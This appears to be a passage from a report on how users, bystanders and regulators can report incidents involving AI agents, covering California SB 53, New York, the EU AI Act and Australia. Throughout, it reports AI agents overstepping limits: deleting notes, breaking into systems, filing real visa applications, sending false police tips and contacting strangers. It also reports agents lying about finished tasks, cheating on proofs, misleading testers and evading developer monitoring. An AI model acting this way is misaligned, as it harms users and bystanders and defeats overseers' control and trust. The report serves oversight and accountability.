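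For everything else, the person identifies the AI system and describes the problem. Only six fields are required, but they can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the product and the problem. These can include the developer, public incident databases, and a security organization such as CERT, which coordinates responses to software flaws. The person can change the selection, or download the report and send it themselves. By default, the website doesn't keep a copy.

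The design lets people choose from dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues wrote that at launch the demonstration version delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. They didn't name those organizations. Anthropic, Google, CERT and others had advised on the design, but that doesn't mean they had agreed to read the reports. Someone who selects a company and sees its name in the finished list could easily believe that the company has the report, so the site should state which recipients have received it.

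FLARE-AI also seems better suited to researchers than to Ana. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and the people who tested early versions by filing reports were security researchers. Even they found some terms ambiguous and asked for more chances to answer "unknown," which the team added. Ana would have little idea whether someone could misuse the fault she found. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it doesn't prepare reports in the format a particular regulator requires.

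Sending the same 504 reports to five organizations instead of one would raise the total review time from 84 hours to 420, if each organization spent ten minutes per report. More people would also see private information and unfixed security flaws. For a case like Ana's, it would be safer to send the full log only to the vendor and give other recipients a short description with the product and version. Those recipients could ask for more if they saw a pattern.

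### Looking for faults that nobody listed

A vendor can write preset options only for problems it has thought of. To find the others, Dai and colleagues propose a public reporting system they call *aggregated individual reporting*. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences, and the organization running the scheme combines the reports over time to describe how the AI system behaves. If a serious pattern appears, the organization takes an action it planned in advance. By contrast, a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, usually deals with each report separately, and an incident database covers many different systems.

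One of their examples is an AI program that writes up doctors' appointments. A doctor who corrects the timing of a patient's pills may consider the error an ordinary slip. If the hospital collects many such corrections, it may find that the program often makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital can then warn its doctors and tell the vendor, although it can't repair the program itself.

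The same could happen with Ana's report. On its own, it is about one bad contact search. But if 30 offices reported misdirected emails, and the logs showed that the agent had searched by weekday each time, the vendor would have found a fault that nobody had listed. To make this possible, the form needs a text box as well as preset options, and someone has to read the text or have software group it.

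Dai and colleagues use an example from vaccine safety to show why combining reports matters. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of reports to the US vaccine safety system indicated that the added risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have identified this group sooner. Reports about agents could similarly be broken down by version, tool, language and type of task.

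The other example is the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which forwards complaints about banks and lenders to those companies, which must respond. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no resulting enforcement or legislation. Each person who complains may get an answer while the underlying problem continues.

The case for combining reports is strong, but it rests mostly on evidence from other fields. Dai and colleagues know of no such public scheme in widespread use for AI. They also leave open how to allow for differences in who reports and what they choose to report. If people whose first language isn't English report less often, for example, a fault that mainly affects them may look rare. Collecting more reports won't correct that if the same people still underreport.

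### A hotline for the agents

In September 2026, two hotlines opened for AI agents to report other agents that misbehave, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, built one of them, the AI Contact Hotline. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) explains how it works. Many agents can open web pages but can't fill in forms or send email. Such an agent can write its message into the web address of a page on Greenblatt's site. When it tries to open that page, the site receives the message.

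The second service, Agent Hotline, lets agents with full internet access send a report with a single command. It also accepts reports from people, and all senders can mark their reports for public viewing.

Some evidence suggests that agents would use a hotline. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. One found a way to cheat and others copied it, but about a quarter of the agents opposed this. They checked the fake proofs, warned the others and complained to the organizers. Some that got no support used the platform's bug-reporting tool instead.

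An agent can report things that no user would see, such as a conversation between two agents in the middle of the night. But its report needs checking as much as a person's does. The agent may have misunderstood what it saw, or an outsider may have hijacked it to accuse another agent. An agent can also overstep by reporting if nobody has given it permission to send information outside the organization. If an agent at Ana's school had reported the misdirected email and quoted it in full, it would have sent the four children's names to another stranger.

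## Reporting to a government

In California, a state office must accept reports about dangerous AI from the public as well as from the companies that make it. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to provide a way to report a *critical safety incident* (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The office's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where anyone can report one confidentially.

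The reporting process must cover four things:

1. The date of the incident
2. The reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. A short and plain statement describing it
4. Whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest developers can afford. The law doesn't define "internal use," but it presumably means use inside the company that developed the model.

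Baude, the law professor whose notes Claude deleted, could have filled in the date on this form and described the deletion in a sentence or two. He could have answered no to the fourth question because he was using a released product. A stranger who received an odd email from an agent couldn't know whether the agent had been released. The second question is harder because it asks for a legal argument, which Baude would have struggled to find even as a law professor.

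### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law recognizes four kinds of incident.

| What happens | What else the law requires |
| --- | --- |
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or changes or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm resulting from it |
| A developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
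| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception |

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

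- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from another kind of source. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't contribute materially.

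### Three ordinary events

If an agent deletes a user's files, the loss could count toward the law's $1 billion threshold, because the law counts intangible property. But if each victim lost $1,000 worth of work, a single incident would have to affect more than a million people. The agent must also have evaded someone's control or done something resembling a crime. Deletion could qualify more easily if it hurt someone, for example if a hospital's agent erased a record of a patient's allergy and the patient then received the wrong drug. Even then, the incident might not count as "loss of control," which the law doesn't define, because the agent might have been using permissions the hospital gave it.

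An agent that lies about finishing a task doesn't qualify either. The law's only clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Grok's invented ticket numbers fall outside it because they deceived a user.

The third event, contacting a stranger without permission, usually does not qualify because nobody is physically hurt. MJ Rathbun's published attack on Scott Shambaugh would not qualify, and neither would the false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, although the tip might have if officers had acted on it and injured someone. Even extorting $5,000 from a stranger would not qualify, because extortion counts only as part of a catastrophic risk.

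So none of the three qualifies in its ordinary form. The one kind of incident that requires no actual harm happens between a model and its developer, so users and bystanders can rarely see it, and the developer's employees are much better placed to report it.

Far more serious events also fail to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met it. These cases include the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

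### What California does with a report

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

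The office or the state's attorney general can pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The reporting section does not require the office to reply to whoever filed the report. It also does not require the office to forward the report to the vendor, a step the US product safety agency must take with complaints about household goods.

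Cal OES gives no figures on how many people have used the portal. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed, so the totals will leave out any reports from the public that nobody reviews.

Another part of SB 53 is probably more useful to someone like Baude. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them. The law sets no minimum level of harm for getting in touch, but it doesn't require developers to reply.

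### New York's portal for AI workers

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), her office wants information about how companies develop AI products, including possible violations of state or federal law.

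The alert also mentions "others with information about possible violations," but its guidance is for workers with inside knowledge. A receptionist who has seen an agent email the wrong patient usually doesn't have the kind of information the office wants, such as an engineer's knowledge that the company ignored warnings about the agent. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reports that in November James also set up a unit to protect New Yorkers' safety and privacy from AI harms.

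New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give the public a separate way to report. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the Act's reporting process must cover the same four items as California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but Fischer and Presta find that the definition of an incident is essentially the same. An Illinois law with the same 72-hour deadline and much the same definition also takes effect at the start of 2027. Ordinary users in all three states will therefore face the same obstacle.

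### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm, but most of its relevant duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. The dates below also draw on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

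| Duty or right | What it covers | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendors and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | All AI systems | February 2, 2025, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| People can oversee and stop the system | High-risk systems | December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses; August 2, 2028, for regulated products |
| Deployers monitor the system and notify others of danger | High-risk systems | The same two dates |
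| Vendors report serious incidents | High-risk systems | August 2, 2026, but with little practical effect before the two dates above |
| Developers report serious incidents | The most powerful general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Anyone can complain to an authority | Breaches of the Act | August 2, 2026 |

EU law originally required vendors and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of skill. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and burdened small ones. If a dental practice gave its receptionists a sheet of instructions, that would probably count as one such measure. Phishing training changes behavior very little, so employers could never realistically have guaranteed that their staff would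 spot a misbehaving agent.

The human oversight rules are more demanding. Vendors must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But HAT-Lab's low hit rates suggest that an employer who uses an agent to screen job applicants could follow these rules and still miss a hijacking.

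Deployers must also monitor a high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using it. After a serious incident, they must inform the vendor immediately and then the authority. If a recruiter complains to a manager about such a system, their employer could therefore be legally required to report the problem. People who use an agent for purely private purposes don't count as deployers under the Act, so they have no such duty.

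A *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Vendors of high-risk systems normally have up to 15 days to report one, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for disruption of infrastructure.

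One serious injury is enough to qualify under these rules, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 people. Of the three ordinary events, contacting a stranger is the most likely to qualify, for instance if the agent revealed personal data in breach of someone's rights. Deleting files would count only if the loss was serious, and a lie about finishing a task would count only if it led to one of the listed harms. But an agent that books appointments or sends a music school's emails is unlikely to be high-risk, so its vendor would probably have no duty to report under these rules, even if the harm was clear.

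The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems formally began in August 2026, but the rules that define those systems don't apply until the later dates. High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Vendors update agents often, so many agents may soon lose this exemption, though it isn't obvious which updates count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

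Bystanders can complain, as well as users and victims. Anyone who complains needs grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, but an agent can delete a folder without any breach of it. National authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, though this doesn't guarantee that they will investigate each one.

The EU's AI Office is now solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. That would generally include Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agents. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the office will receive the serious-incident reports for these systems. If a national authority asks the office to act on one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will.

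The attack on Hugging Face has already tested the rules for powerful models. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, since it arguably caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

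### The case for looking beyond the largest developers

California and New York both focus on models trained with enormous computing power. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus misses much of the danger from agents. What an agent can do depends on how independently it acts, where it is used and which tools it has. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions.

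Matias and Zhang also point to *open-weight* models, which people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see what happens there, so a reporting duty that falls only on developers will miss many incidents. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads between devices. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. They therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include the businesses that build and deploy agents.

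They are also concerned that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. There are no common standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. They argue that the RAISE Act gives some organizations a reason to avoid reporting. Their remedies include making reports easier to file and setting strict rules for recording and limiting conflicts of interest.

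The argument about coverage is persuasive, and it implies that reports from users and bystanders matter more. When no vendor has a log, a person who saw the result may be the only outside witness. But Matias and Zhang don't show that such people would report accurately, and the worm was a research demonstration rather than an attack on the public.

Their criteria would also be harder to apply than a computing threshold. A company can estimate how much computing power it has used, but it may be unsure whether its scheduling agent is "autonomous." California's lawmakers chose a narrow law partly to avoid burdening smaller companies. They acknowledged that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, and Matias and Zhang think they now do.

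### Plans in Australia and the United States

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorization from an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox, so even a large vendor can apparently fail to get a report to the right people. Following the breach, Australia plans to regulate the largest developers.

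On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a planned AI safety regulator and accepted all the recommendations of an inquiry into the breach, including possible changes to criminal law. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that developers would have to notify the government quickly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior," meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That could cover far more than California's definition, because such incidents needn't involve an injury. But the regulator doesn't exist yet, the government hasn't set the penalties, and the duty would apply to companies and wouldn't give users a place to complain.

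The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). However, Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

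Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the definition fits a case in which Claude, unable to load a practice form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website.

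The definition excludes cases caused mainly by instructions an outsider planted, so hijacked agents generally belong under ordinary cybersecurity reporting. Users can rarely tell whether an agent was hijacked, so a public form that used this distinction would need to let people answer "I don't know." This is hardly an issue for now, because both the guidance and the planned process are for developers.

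### How serious an incident should be before someone reports it

The federal guidance also sets up channels for sharing *near misses*, events that could have become control incidents but didn't. Hoefer supports this because near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed once in an accident. The visa applications, for example, did little harm because the State Department processed none of them. But Claude submitted them in May and August, so an early report might have prevented some of the later ones.

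High reporting thresholds can also hide the cause of a serious problem. A form limited to deaths and injuries would probably have excluded the complaints from Chevrolet Cobalt drivers that helped a state trooper explain a fatal crash.

The first argument against low reporting thresholds is the work they create. Reviewing 20,000 of the incidents that vendors and outside researchers were investigating in September 2026, at an hour each, would take an agency about 11 people working full-time for a year. Companies afraid of penalties might also report every trivial event, which would make the important ones harder to find.

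More reporting could also make the reports less candid. Hoefer notes that a detailed account of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would help anyone suing or prosecuting the company. California reduces this risk by keeping reports confidential, but that prevents outside researchers and other deployers from learning from them.

For developers, the early-warning argument seems stronger at present. If even the attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly qualify, the state laws are much more likely to produce too few reports than too many. Developers could report serious incidents at once and minor ones in a monthly summary, so that an agency wouldn't have to open 20,000 separate files.

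Weak reports are a bigger worry when they come from the public, because a state office has no activity logs to help it tell true reports from false alarms. With a low reporting threshold, the office would need more staff and a way to get evidence from vendors. California has avoided this problem by setting a high threshold and not requiring the office to read what people send.
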